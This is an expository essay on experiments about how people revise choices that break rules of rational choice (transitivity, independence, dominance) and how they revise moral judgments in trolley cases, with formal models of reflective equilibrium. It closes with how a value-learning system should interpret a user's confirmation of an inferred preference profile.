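Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already share. A user might endorse seeing less hostility but not less disagreement, and she can't express that by rating one post at a time.

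## Rules of rational choice: what people change when their choices break a rule they accept

Suppose Ruth chooses flat A over flat B because it is closer to her work, B over C because it is cheaper, and C over A because it is quieter. No set of weights can account for all three choices, because the formula gives each flat a single score, and A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The site will therefore attribute at least one of the choices to the random part of the formula, treating it as a mistake. This does no harm if Ruth agrees that she made a mistake, but if she stands by all three choices, the site has replaced her values with more consistent ones.

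Her choices break an axiom, or general rule of consistent choice, called transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The student who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other also gave answers that no single score could produce, but nobody had asked him beforehand which rules he wanted to follow. Other experimenters have asked people this, then observed what they changed when their choices broke a rule they had accepted.

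### From Allais to Gilboa's test

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices to discredit independence, one of the rules behind the standard theory of rational choice under risk. In the first, a person chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she chooses between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second.

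To see why this breaks the rule, imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Whichever option she takes, tickets 12 to 100 pay 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence implies that she should ignore those tickets. On tickets 1 to 11, both choices offer the same two options. One pays 100 million on all eleven tickets, and the other pays 500 million on ten of them and nothing on the other. She should therefore take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

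Allais thought a sensible person could refuse. Mongin (2019) explains that his main reason was that a very prudent person may take a guarantee when there is one and otherwise go by average winnings. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who defended independence, first gave the answers Allais expected, then changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error."

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them break several such rules, discussed the conflicts with them, and let them change their answers. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that his participants found transitivity convincing and wanted to correct their violations of it. But early studies like his were small, and the experimenters often guided the discussion. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky got a different result for independence. They showed 29 people written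 arguments for and against their answers to problems like Allais's, with no money at stake, and few changed their answers.

*Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) proposed defining rationality by people's reactions. Behavior is irrational for a person if she wants to change it after someone explains the analysis of it to her. New facts don't count, so regretting a lost bet doesn't make the bet irrational. By this test, Savage's first answers were irrational for him, but the same answers could be rational for Allais.

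Gilboa points out an odd consequence. Suppose two people give Allais's answers, and a theorist explains independence to both. The one who understands and changes her answers counts as having been irrational, while the one who understands nothing and keeps his answers counts as having been rational. Refusing to change a choice can show that a person endorses it only if that person understands the objection.

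### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) revived the debate with an experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, commit themselves to rules before testing them.

In the first stage, participants saw rules as diagrams in which colored circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice or to make the choice themselves. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and later chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Any decision in the experiment could determine a participant's pay, so accepting a rule on these terms comes close to endorsing it.

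People might accept a rule to please the experimenter or to avoid the effort of choosing, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of each rule. Reversed transitivity, for instance, gives C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C.

| Rule | What it requires | Accepted the rule | Accepted its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Choose A over B if, for every amount, A gives at least as good a chance of winning more than that, and sometimes a better one | 90% | 9% |
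| Consistency | If you choose A over B once, always choose A over B | 85% | 5% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 11% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from just A and B | 83% | 12% |
| Independence | If you choose A over B, choose a chance of A over the same chance of B when you would otherwise get C either way | 83% | 14% |
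| Branch independence | If two lotteries have a part in common, swapping that part for another in both should not change your choice | 82% | 15% |

On average, about 85% of people accepted each rule, and only about 10% accepted its reverse, so they were not agreeing to everything.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries. Many of these choices had led people to break these rules in earlier studies. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it no less often than those who had declined it. The rates were 30% and 24%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

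In the third stage, called reconciliation, each participant saw every conflict between a rule she had accepted and her own choices. In one example, the black lottery offered a 20% chance of $10, the gray a 40% chance of $6, and the white a 20% chance of $7. A participant had chosen black from all three but gray when white was missing. White is a worse version of black, so she had no obvious reason to let it affect her choice between black and gray. The screen showed which choice the rule required. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

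People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts and gave up the rule in 13%. They left the conflict unresolved in 37% and made some other combination of changes in the remaining 3%. These percentages varied greatly by rule.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
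| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck take a revised choice as a sign that the original was a mistake. By that standard, mistaken choices were far more common than mistaken rules. The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on dominance, which produced two-fifths of the conflicts because more questions tested it and people often broke it. Giving the six rules equal weight would raise the figure to about 57%.

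But changing a choice to fit a rule doesn't always mean correcting an error. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched all of them to follow the rule. This person may have had no clear preference and used the rule to settle near ties.

The conflicts that people left unresolved are the hardest to interpret. Some participants were probably tired. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, and so led them to accept more rules, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last. Others may have wanted to keep the rule in general but make an exception, which Gilboa and two colleagues have argued is natural. But in an experiment Mongin proposes for identifying rational people, anyone who endorses a rule and still persists in breaking it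 counts as irrational. Under Gilboa's test, the same person counts as rational, provided she really has no wish to change.

### Which rules hold up

People changed their choices to fit a reversed rule in 20% of conflicts, although hardly anyone can have thought these rules sensible. So some revisions in the third stage must come from confusion or a habit of deferring to whatever rule is on the screen.

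For independence, this may account for most of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its reverse equally often. Those who changed their choices to fit independence took 28 seconds on average to make their first click, while those who gave up the rule took 41 seconds. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices about twice as often as they gave up the rule (36% against 17%), while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. These results are only correlations, and a quick response can also reflect a strong preference, but they don't suggest that careful thought leads people to independence.

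Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the laboratory data for each rule separately, counting each person once per rule regardless of how many conflicts they had. Participants changed their choices significantly more often for the real rule than for its reverse only with transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four rules as mistakes.

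This conclusion is too strong for the consistency rule. People corrected 79% of their conflicts with this rule, more than for any other, but so few had accepted the reversed rule that the comparison rests on only seven conflicts. Branch independence has the same problem. The evidence is stronger for independence, where the larger online study also found no difference, and for dominance, where people were, if anything, more willing to change their choices to fit the reversed rule.

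Bayle and colleagues then tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives in a new online experiment with 451 people. Those who had accepted the rule and broken it changed their choices to correct an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The difference was statistically significant, so the original finding for this rule was replicated. But the laboratory participants had corrected 71% on the same measure. The online participants also understood less or cared less, since 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its reverse. At least 29% must have accepted both, although the two rules always require opposite choices.

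To explain the differences between rules, Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to notice violations of the more complicated ones. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved lotteries within lotteries in this experiment. They also suggest that people who break independence reject it. People who don't understand a rule will leave their choices alone, as will people who understand and reject it, but a clearer explanation would change only the first group's minds.

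### Hearing an argument

An argument about a specific decision is easier to follow than a diagram of colored circles. In 2024, the economists Humphrey and Kruse used Slovic and Tversky's method again, with real money and 147 people. Participants made two choices like Allais's, read an argument against their choices, and chose again. Those who had broken independence read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it.

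The number of people who broke the rule barely changed, from 60 before reading to 61 afterward. Just over half of the participants did not switch, but 32 of the 60 who had broken the rule now followed it, and 33 of the 87 who had followed it now broke it. Many participants may therefore have constructed their preference as they read.

At first, the violations were split about equally between two opposite patterns, but afterward 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern of choosing the safer option when there was one and the riskier option when both were long shots. Sixteen people switched from the opposite pattern, which has no known argument in its favor, to following the rule, and only two switched the other way. People may be readiest to call a violation a mistake when they can't think of a reason for it. This would also help explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were so willing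 to correct their choices when a worse version of one lottery had influenced them.

### A violation someone might defend

Even dominance, the most popular rule in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, can conflict with a reason that people take seriously. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving regret. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and that number determines what each of two lotteries pays.

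| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 also has a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for Lottery 2. Lottery 1 is therefore better by the dominance rule, and its average payment is €9.78 compared with €9.42.

But someone who takes Lottery 1 and sees the number 90 will get nothing and know that she could have had €30. With Lottery 2, the most she can miss out on is €21. Suppose that large misses bother her disproportionately, so that missing €30 feels as bad as losing €9, missing €21 as bad as losing €4.41, and missing €9 as bad as losing €0.81. Subtracting the average regret gives:

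Lottery 1: 9.78 − (0.18 × 0.81) − (0.20 × 9) ≈ 7.83

Lottery 2: 9.42 − (0.20 × 4.41) − (0.42 × 0.81) ≈ 8.20

She prefers Lottery 2 even though she can add correctly. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries but smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people also chose Lottery 2.

A defender of dominance could rearrange the table so that both lotteries pay €30 on the same numbers. Lottery 1 would then pay at least as much as Lottery 2 whatever number came up, and hardly anyone would choose Lottery 2. The defender could argue that the arrangement shouldn't matter, because it doesn't change the chance of winning any prize. The person choosing could answer that it changes what she will know she has missed, and that she has to live with that knowledge. They disagree about whether regret is part of the outcome or a feeling she should learn to ignore. A system that fitted weights only to prizes and probabilities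 would leave regret out of the outcome without asking her whether it belongs there.

### Why a similar experiment found the opposite

Herweg and colleagues ran a modified version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment in Bonn, with lotteries chosen so that regret could give people a reason to break a rule. The main analysis covers 237 people and four rules, or 948 person-rule pairs. In 59% of these pairs, the person never broke the rule.

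The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and changed her choices to fit it. They called it intentional if she ended up not wanting the rule and still broke it. These two categories covered about 25% of the combinations, and about 70% of those were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence, the rule that Allais's choices break.

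Both experiments asked people about rules, then choices, then revisions, so some difference in design or counting must explain their opposite results. The clearest candidate is whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who had declined the rule. When Herweg and colleagues left those people out of their data, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. Mistakes then outnumbered intentional violations for every rule except branch independence, although the difference was statistically significant only for dominance.

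This can't be the whole explanation, because few of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had declined a rule. The reported rates imply that these people broke the rules they had declined about 69 times. Even if all of those violations had been intentional, the original experiment would have had about 128 intentional violations and 218 mistakes. In Bonn, people were much less willing to accept the rules. The average acceptance rate was 61%, and for branch independence it was 40%, compared with 82% in Ohio.

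The reversed rules may have contributed to that gap. Critics of the original experiment, including Humphrey and Kruse, suspect that these absurd rules made the sensible ones look better. Herweg and colleagues therefore left the reversed rules out, but they also redrew the diagrams and called the rules "choice assistants". No experiment has yet changed only whether the reversed rules are included, so nobody knows how much they matter.

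How the lotteries were displayed seems to matter less than the researchers expected. About half of the 237 people saw tables like the one above and the others saw the same information as lists, but the two groups behaved similarly. Another 112 people saw only each lottery's prizes and chances, as in the original experiment, with nothing to show which prizes went together. Nobody broke dominance in this format, because the better lottery was obvious. For the other three rules, the intentional share was still between 71% and 87%.

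That last result also makes it less clear what "intentional" means here. When people saw only prizes and chances, the consistency test amounted to asking the same question twice. Anticipated regret could hardly explain two different answers, yet the researchers classified 71% of the clear violations as intentional. Some people may have liked both lotteries about equally, or wanted to try each once. They could have had no objection to the rule and still seen nothing to correct.

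The definitions make this more likely. A violation counted as a mistake only if the person went back and changed a choice. Someone who declined the rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counted as an intentional violator, even if she was only tired or indifferent. Herweg and colleagues point out that people changed their minds about the rule in 29% of intentional cases, compared with 3% of mistakes, so fatigue can't explain all the intentional cases. But in the other 71%, people had declined the rule before they knew which choices it would affect, and never reconsidered.

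A better test would ask people to accept or decline the rule behind their violation, such as "avoid the option you might regret most". Mongin argues that a theorist's defense of a choice supplies only a possible reason for it, which becomes the person's actual reason if she follows a general rule that supports the choice and is prepared to answer for that rule. Neither experiment offered people a rule about regret, so the results can't distinguish people who hold such a rule from those who just didn't care to revise their choices.

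### Before or after revision

Whichever explanation is right, an estimate of someone's values will depend on whether it uses her choices from before or after revision. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball studied how people revise decisions about investing retirement savings. Without presenting an axiom, they asked people to make the same decisions in different forms, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. Herweg and colleagues report that, on average, people revised their answers toward what the independence axiom requires.

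An adviser who estimated people's risk tolerance from their first answers could therefore recommend a different investment from one who used the revised answers. The revised answers are a better basis for the decision, because people gave them after seeing the conflict. But they may be poor predictors of what people will do next time, when nobody points out the conflict. The students in Ohio broke the rules they had accepted as often as those they had declined.

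Before fitting any weights, the site could show Ruth that her choices among the three flats form a circle. She might decide that she had overlooked the noise when she compared A with B, and change that choice. If she stands by all three choices, no ranking can represent them, and the site should not use one to pick a flat for her. It could instead ask her to choose from all three flats together, which she has not yet done.

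## Principles against cases: how people revise moral judgments

In the Ohio lottery experiment, people changed their choices to fit a rule more often than they gave up the rule. People may give up moral principles more readily, because they can be much surer that it is wrong to push a stranger off a bridge than that they prefer one lottery to another. Reflective equilibrium allows people to revise either the principle or the judgment. In experiments they do both, and the outcome can depend on which case they consider first.

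### Two answers and three ways to make them fit

Most of these experiments use variations on two cases that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man.

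Suppose Ruth gives these two answers to a model that is learning her moral values. If the model counts only lives, it can't fit both answers, because each action kills one person and saves five. The model could add a penalty for pushing because it uses the man's death as a means of saving the others. The doctrine of double effect treats this as worse than killing as a side effect, which is what happens on the side track. Or the model could add a penalty for physical contact. If each life counts for 1, both actions score 5 − 1 = 4 before penalties, so the penalties must total more than 4 to make pushing wrong. Ruth's two answers aren't enough to determine how much of that total comes from contact and how much from using someone as a means.

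A third case can separate the two features. The bystander pulls a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor, so he is still used as a means but nobody touches him. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) had people rate such actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Pushing averaged 5.3, dropping 4.5 and flipping the switch 3.7. Physical contact and using someone as a means each made the average rating about 0.8 points worse.

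The model might instead start with a simpler principle, "always save the most lives", which fits Ruth's answer about the switch. When it shows her that this principle would require pushing the man, she has three ways to make the principle and her answers consistent. She can keep the principle and agree to push. She can replace it with "never kill" and decide not to flip the switch. Or she can keep both answers and add an exception to the principle, such as one based on the doctrine of double effect.

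### When a case changes a principle

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether one case could weaken people's belief in a principle. In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. For one group the last story was Transplant, in which the only way to save five dying patients is to kill someone for his organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. The control group never read Transplant. Everyone then used a slider to rate their agreement with several statements, including that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

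About six hours later, 67 of the participants returned and rated the principle again. In the first session, the returning participants who had read Transplant had agreed with the principle 0.79 standard deviations less than those in the control group. In the second session, the gap was still 0.59 standard deviations, although nobody had read Transplant again.

In a second experiment, which 117 people completed, some participants did not rate the principle until the second session. If we picked at random one of these participants who had read Transplant and one who had not, the one who had not would agree with the principle more 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. Among people who had also rated the principle in the first session, the figure was 80%. The story seems to have affected people's view of the principle even when nobody asked them about it right away.

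About two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return, although their first ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who did. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the experiments can't show which individuals changed their minds. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. These people may have learned what the principle meant from the Transplant story, in which case their earlier agreement would not have been endorsement.

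The experiments also let participants revise only the principle. Participants judged Transplant first and never returned to it after rating the principle, so we don't know how many would have revised their judgment of the case instead. Reflective equilibrium allows people to revise either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", so someone can be surer of a broad principle than of her reaction to a strange case.

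Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell (2016) argued in *Deontological Coherence* that moral judgments and principles influence each other, shifting until they are mutually supporting. They drew on earlier experiments in which Holyoak and Dan Simon had people decide a lawsuit over a message on an electronic bulletin board. Participants rated general claims relevant to the case, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. By the time they reached a verdict, they agreed more with the claims that supported it. If moral reasoning works the same way, Ruth's agreement with a principle may partly result from the case she has just judged.

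### Considering two cases together

People may also judge a case differently when they see it next to another. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, randomly assigned 300 people to three groups. One group could divert a boxcar, killing one person to save three. Another could drop a man through a trapdoor to save five. The third group faced both emergencies at once and could either do nothing or flip one switch, with no time to flip both.

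| What people chose | Diverting alone | Dropping alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert, saving three | 75.5% | – | 18.1% |
| Drop the man, saving five | – | 41% | 45% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 59% | 37.2% |

Much of the fall in support for diverting doesn't require anyone to change their mind, because someone who would both divert and drop when she saw each case alone can choose dropping in the combined case to save more people. But at most 41% of people would do both, so at least 34.5% would divert but not drop. These people would have diverted in the combined case if their judgments had stayed the same. Only 18.1% of participants did, so roughly half of the people who distinguished between the two actions seem to have stopped doing so. Doing nothing accounts for most of the difference.

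Considering the cases together made people less likely to choose one of Ruth's three options, keeping both answers and adding an exception. Some moved to "never kill", but many of them may not have held that principle firmly. In a second experiment, Barak-Corren and colleagues told people that their first choice was no longer available and asked them to choose again. Of the 62 people who had first chosen to do nothing, 37 then chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert. They may have found diverting hard to defend, or may have first chosen to do nothing to avoid a painful decision.

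In an earlier study by Cushman and colleagues, few people could explain why they judged such cases differently by appealing to the difference between a means and a side effect. But people often agree with that distinction when someone states it for them. In the 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, more than half of the participants said that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. A model that inferred the doctrine of double effect from Ruth's answers might therefore get a "yes" when it showed her the principle in words, even if she would abandon the distinction when she compared the cases. (She could also consistently think that killing as a means is worse but that saving two more lives outweighs the difference.)

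### Which case comes first

People can reach different conclusions about the same cases depending on the order in which they see them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers no less than other people. Their result bears on what Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defense, the argument by critics of earlier experiments that untrained people's reactions reveal little about those of experts.

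The 2015 follow-up gave philosophers a better chance to resist the effect of order. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and either the push or the trapdoor case, in random order. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

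People gave flipping the switch an average of 3.2 on the seven-point scale of badness when they rated it first, but 4.2 when they had already rated pushing or dropping the man. The average rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 24% of people rated flipping the switch and pushing the same when the switch came first, but 45% did so when pushing came first.

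The forced delay did not measurably reduce the effect, although people in that group took about twice as long to answer. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on the subject were affected as much as the rest. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the switch case the same as the push or trapdoor case rose from 26% when the switch came first to 56% when it came second. That comparison involved only 99 people, so it doesn't show that specialists were more susceptible than other philosophers.

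The evidence that order also changes the principles people accept is weaker. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when the cases came in one order and 46% when they came in the other. In the 2015 follow-up, 59% endorsed it when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, the follow-up had too few philosophers in conditions like the original's to rule out an effect under those conditions.

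The cases people had seen did have some effect on the principles they accepted. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after judging the push case, compared with 50% after the trapdoor case. The man's death is equally a means in both cases, so the physical push should not have mattered. People may have wanted a principle that explained their strong reaction to pushing, and accepted the one the researchers offered.

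### How order can decide the outcome

Even someone who resolves every conflict by the same sensible rule can end up in different places. Suppose Ruth holds four beliefs, with these levels of confidence out of 10:

- Pushing the man is wrong: 9
- Always save the most lives: 7
- Never kill: 6
- Flipping the switch is right: 5

Whenever two of her beliefs conflict, she gives up the one she is less sure of. Suppose a model first shows her that saving the most lives would require pushing the man, so she gives up "always save the most lives". It then shows her that flipping the switch kills someone, so she gives up the belief that she should flip it. She ends up with "never kill" and refuses to act in either case.

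Now suppose the model starts with the conflict between "always save the most lives" and "never kill". She gives up "never kill". When the model shows her that saving the most lives would require pushing the man, she gives up "always save the most lives" too. She still thinks that flipping the switch is right and pushing is wrong, and no conflict remains. She began with the same beliefs and applied the same rule, but ended with a different answer about the switch.

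She could avoid this difference by reconsidering what she had given up. In the second sequence, she gave up "never kill" only in favor of a principle she later rejected. If she brought it back, she would choose it over flipping the switch and reach the same position as in the first sequence. A system that shows each conflict once and records the result would not give her that chance.

### A formal model of the adjustment

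Philosophers have usually described reflective equilibrium loosely, without saying how much a simple principle is worth compared with a judgment it contradicts. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a set of rules that a computer can follow. Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical connections among them. A person's "commitments" are the sentences she accepts, and her "theory" is a set of sentences from the same list that serve as principles. Each combination of commitments and theory gets a score:

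Z = (weight A × account) + (weight S × systematicity) + (weight F × faithfulness)

The three weights add up to 1. Account is high when the theory implies what a person accepts and little else. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness is high when she has kept most of her initial judgments. The computer first holds her commitments fixed and looks for the theory with the highest score, then holds the theory fixed and looks for the best commitments. It repeats these steps until neither changes.

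*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives an example with three starting judgments: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a bystander may flip a switch to divert a trolley from five people to one, and a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. One possible principle is that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. This principle implies the judgments about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about the switch.

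Simplified scores show the trade-off. Suppose that account is 1 whenever the theory and the commitments match exactly, systematicity is 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness is the share of the starting judgments that the person keeps. If she keeps all three judgments, she needs each one as a separate principle. If she adopts the single principle, she loses her judgment about the switch. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the scores are:

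Keep all three judgments: 0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.77

Adopt the single principle: 0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 2/3 ≈ 0.97

The single principle scores highest, so she should stop flipping the switch. Freivogel got the same result from the full model with these weights. But if systematicity and faithfulness swap weights in the simplified version, keeping all three judgments scores 0.93 and the single principle 0.88. Someone who cares more about preserving her first judgments than about having a simple theory should keep flipping the switch. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights or lets each person choose her own.

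They proved that the score never falls during the process and that the process always ends. Real people have no such guarantee. An online comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, suggests that someone who keeps reviewing old arguments might never settle, or might settle on different views depending on the order of the arguments. Even in the model, the process can stop short of the best possible score, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. In one set of 500 simulations with random starting commitments, it reached the best score 95% of the time.

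### Whether different starting points converge

Freivogel ran the model from 26,000 random starting points, using lists of seven sentences with no particular content. He considered only outcomes that had the best possible score and in which the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Just over half of the starting points led to at least one such outcome, and 77% of those led to exactly one. The rest could lead to different outcomes because some adjustments were equally good.

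Two people with different starting points usually reached different outcomes. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one such outcome, only 648 (27%) had the same one. But the process brought people closer. In a wider comparison, the share of pairs whose commitments could all be true together rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

Freivogel also tried every possible set of starting commitments for 30 lists of sentences. For a typical list, about 870 starting points led to just 22 different suitable outcomes. This counts against the charge that people can end up believing anything they like, because the model rules out most combinations of beliefs. However, it doesn't rule out any single belief, since on every list, each sentence was part of at least one outcome and its opposite was part of another.

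We can't infer from these proportions how often real people would agree, because the people in the model start from random beliefs about meaningless sentences and never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and found that a community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria, even though each member was certain to reach one.

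### The dispute over justification

Defenders of reflective equilibrium, including Rawls, Daniels and T. M. Scanlon, hold that the judgments that survive this kind of scrutiny are the best available. Nobody can test moral beliefs with an instrument, so a person who rejects one judgment has to rely on others. Scanlon argued that the method has no real alternatives, since anyone who proposes another way of deciding moral questions must defend it with her own judgments.

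Critics reply that surviving scrutiny may not be enough to justify a judgment. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that some people would accept the gambler's fallacy even after reflection. A roulette player who thinks black is "due" after a run of red may also accept the general rule that a long run of one color makes the other more likely. His rule and his judgments fit together, but he is still wrong. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a similar argument about ethics in 2010. They imagined someone whose considered judgments include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. If the rest of his beliefs fit with this one, he could be in equilibrium without being justified.

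A defender can answer that wide reflective equilibrium requires more than a good fit. The gambler would have to consider probability theory, and the believer in random killing would have to consider the arguments against it. Scanlon also thought that people should take known disagreement into account, and learning that nearly everyone rejects his view should unsettle the equilibrium of the believer in random killing. But someone sure enough of an absurd belief can reject each argument because it leads to a conclusion he considers false. A defender could rule out absurd starting points, but then much of the justification for the result would come from the choice of starting points rather than from the adjustment.

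The experimental results are relevant to two factual assumptions in the dispute. They can't show whether an absurd belief would be justified if it survived revision, because everyone could converge on the same principle and still be wrong.

One is that people can supply suitable judgments to start from. Rawls wanted people to use judgments they make when they are calm and well informed, but the philosophers' judgments in the 2015 experiment depended on the order of the cases. They also depended on wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to choose between a program with a certain outcome and a risky one. The share who chose the risky program was 32% when the descriptions gave the number of people each would save, and 79% when they gave the number who would die.

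The other assumption is that further reflection will remove such accidents. The forced delay did not remove them, but it lasted only 15 seconds, and participants did not consider rival theories or revisit their earlier answers. A fairer test would give two groups the same conflicts in different orders, let them revise both principles and judgments over several weeks, and then show each group the other's conclusions and reasons. If the groups ended up closer together, the order effects would look like a problem with first answers, but if they stayed apart, Ruth's final principles would depend partly on which case she happened to see first.

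## What a user's confirmation tells a system that learns values

When Ruth clicks "yes", the rental site should treat the click as evidence that its estimate is right, even though her answers may depend on what she considers first. The more often people say yes to wrong estimates, the weaker that evidence is.

### The arithmetic of a "yes"

In an invented example, a site shows 1,000 users their inferred profiles, 700 of which are right. Users accept a right profile 95% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, so 665 people accept a right profile and 240 accept a wrong one. Of the 905 people who say yes, 73% have a right profile. That is only slightly higher than the 70% of all users whose profiles are right, so a yes is weak evidence that a profile is right. A no is more informative, because only 35 of the 95 people who say no (37%) have a right profile.

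A better question might lead people to accept only 30% of wrong profiles, though it would probably make them reject more right ones too.

| | Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept a right profile | 95% | 85% |
| Users accept a wrong profile | 80% | 30% |
| Share of all users who say yes | 90.5% | 68.5% |
| Chance the profile is right after a "yes" | 73% | 87% |
| Chance the profile is right after a "no" | 37% | 33% |

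A company that judged its confirmation screen by how many people said yes would choose the weak question. The share who say yes also doesn't show how accurate the profiles are. If 90% of profiles were right, and users accepted 95% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, 90.5% of users would again say yes, but now 94% of those who said yes would have a right profile. The designer can't distinguish this system from the less accurate one without measuring how often people accept wrong profiles.

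The kidney experiment suggests measuring this by giving each user one of two opposite profiles at random. If exactly one profile is right for each person, the acceptance rates for the two profiles add up to the rate for right profiles plus the rate for wrong ones. The total in that experiment was 142%, so if people had accepted right profiles 95% of the time, they would have accepted wrong ones 47% of the time. But many participants probably had no settled view, in which case neither profile was right. Opposite profiles are also easier to tell apart than 75 euros and 90 euros.

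### Ways to ask a better question

The site could ask Ruth what ten minutes are worth to her before it shows its own estimate. If she writes 150 euros and then accepts 75, the mismatch shows that something is wrong, which her "yes" alone would not have shown. Answering first takes her some effort, and her own account may be wrong or incomplete. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe a participant who wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Still, people's accounts can be a useful check. In the experiments on choosing homes, the weights people stated predicted their choices on another day nearly as well as fitted weights did.

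The site could also show Ruth its estimate among four plausible alternatives, without saying which is which, and ask her to pick one. Suppose people whose estimate is right recognize it half the time and otherwise guess. They will pick it 60% of the time. People whose estimate is wrong will pick it 20% of the time if they are only guessing. If 700 of 1,000 profiles are right, 420 people would pick a right estimate and 60 a wrong one, so if Ruth picks the site's estimate, the probability that it is right rises from 70% to 88%.

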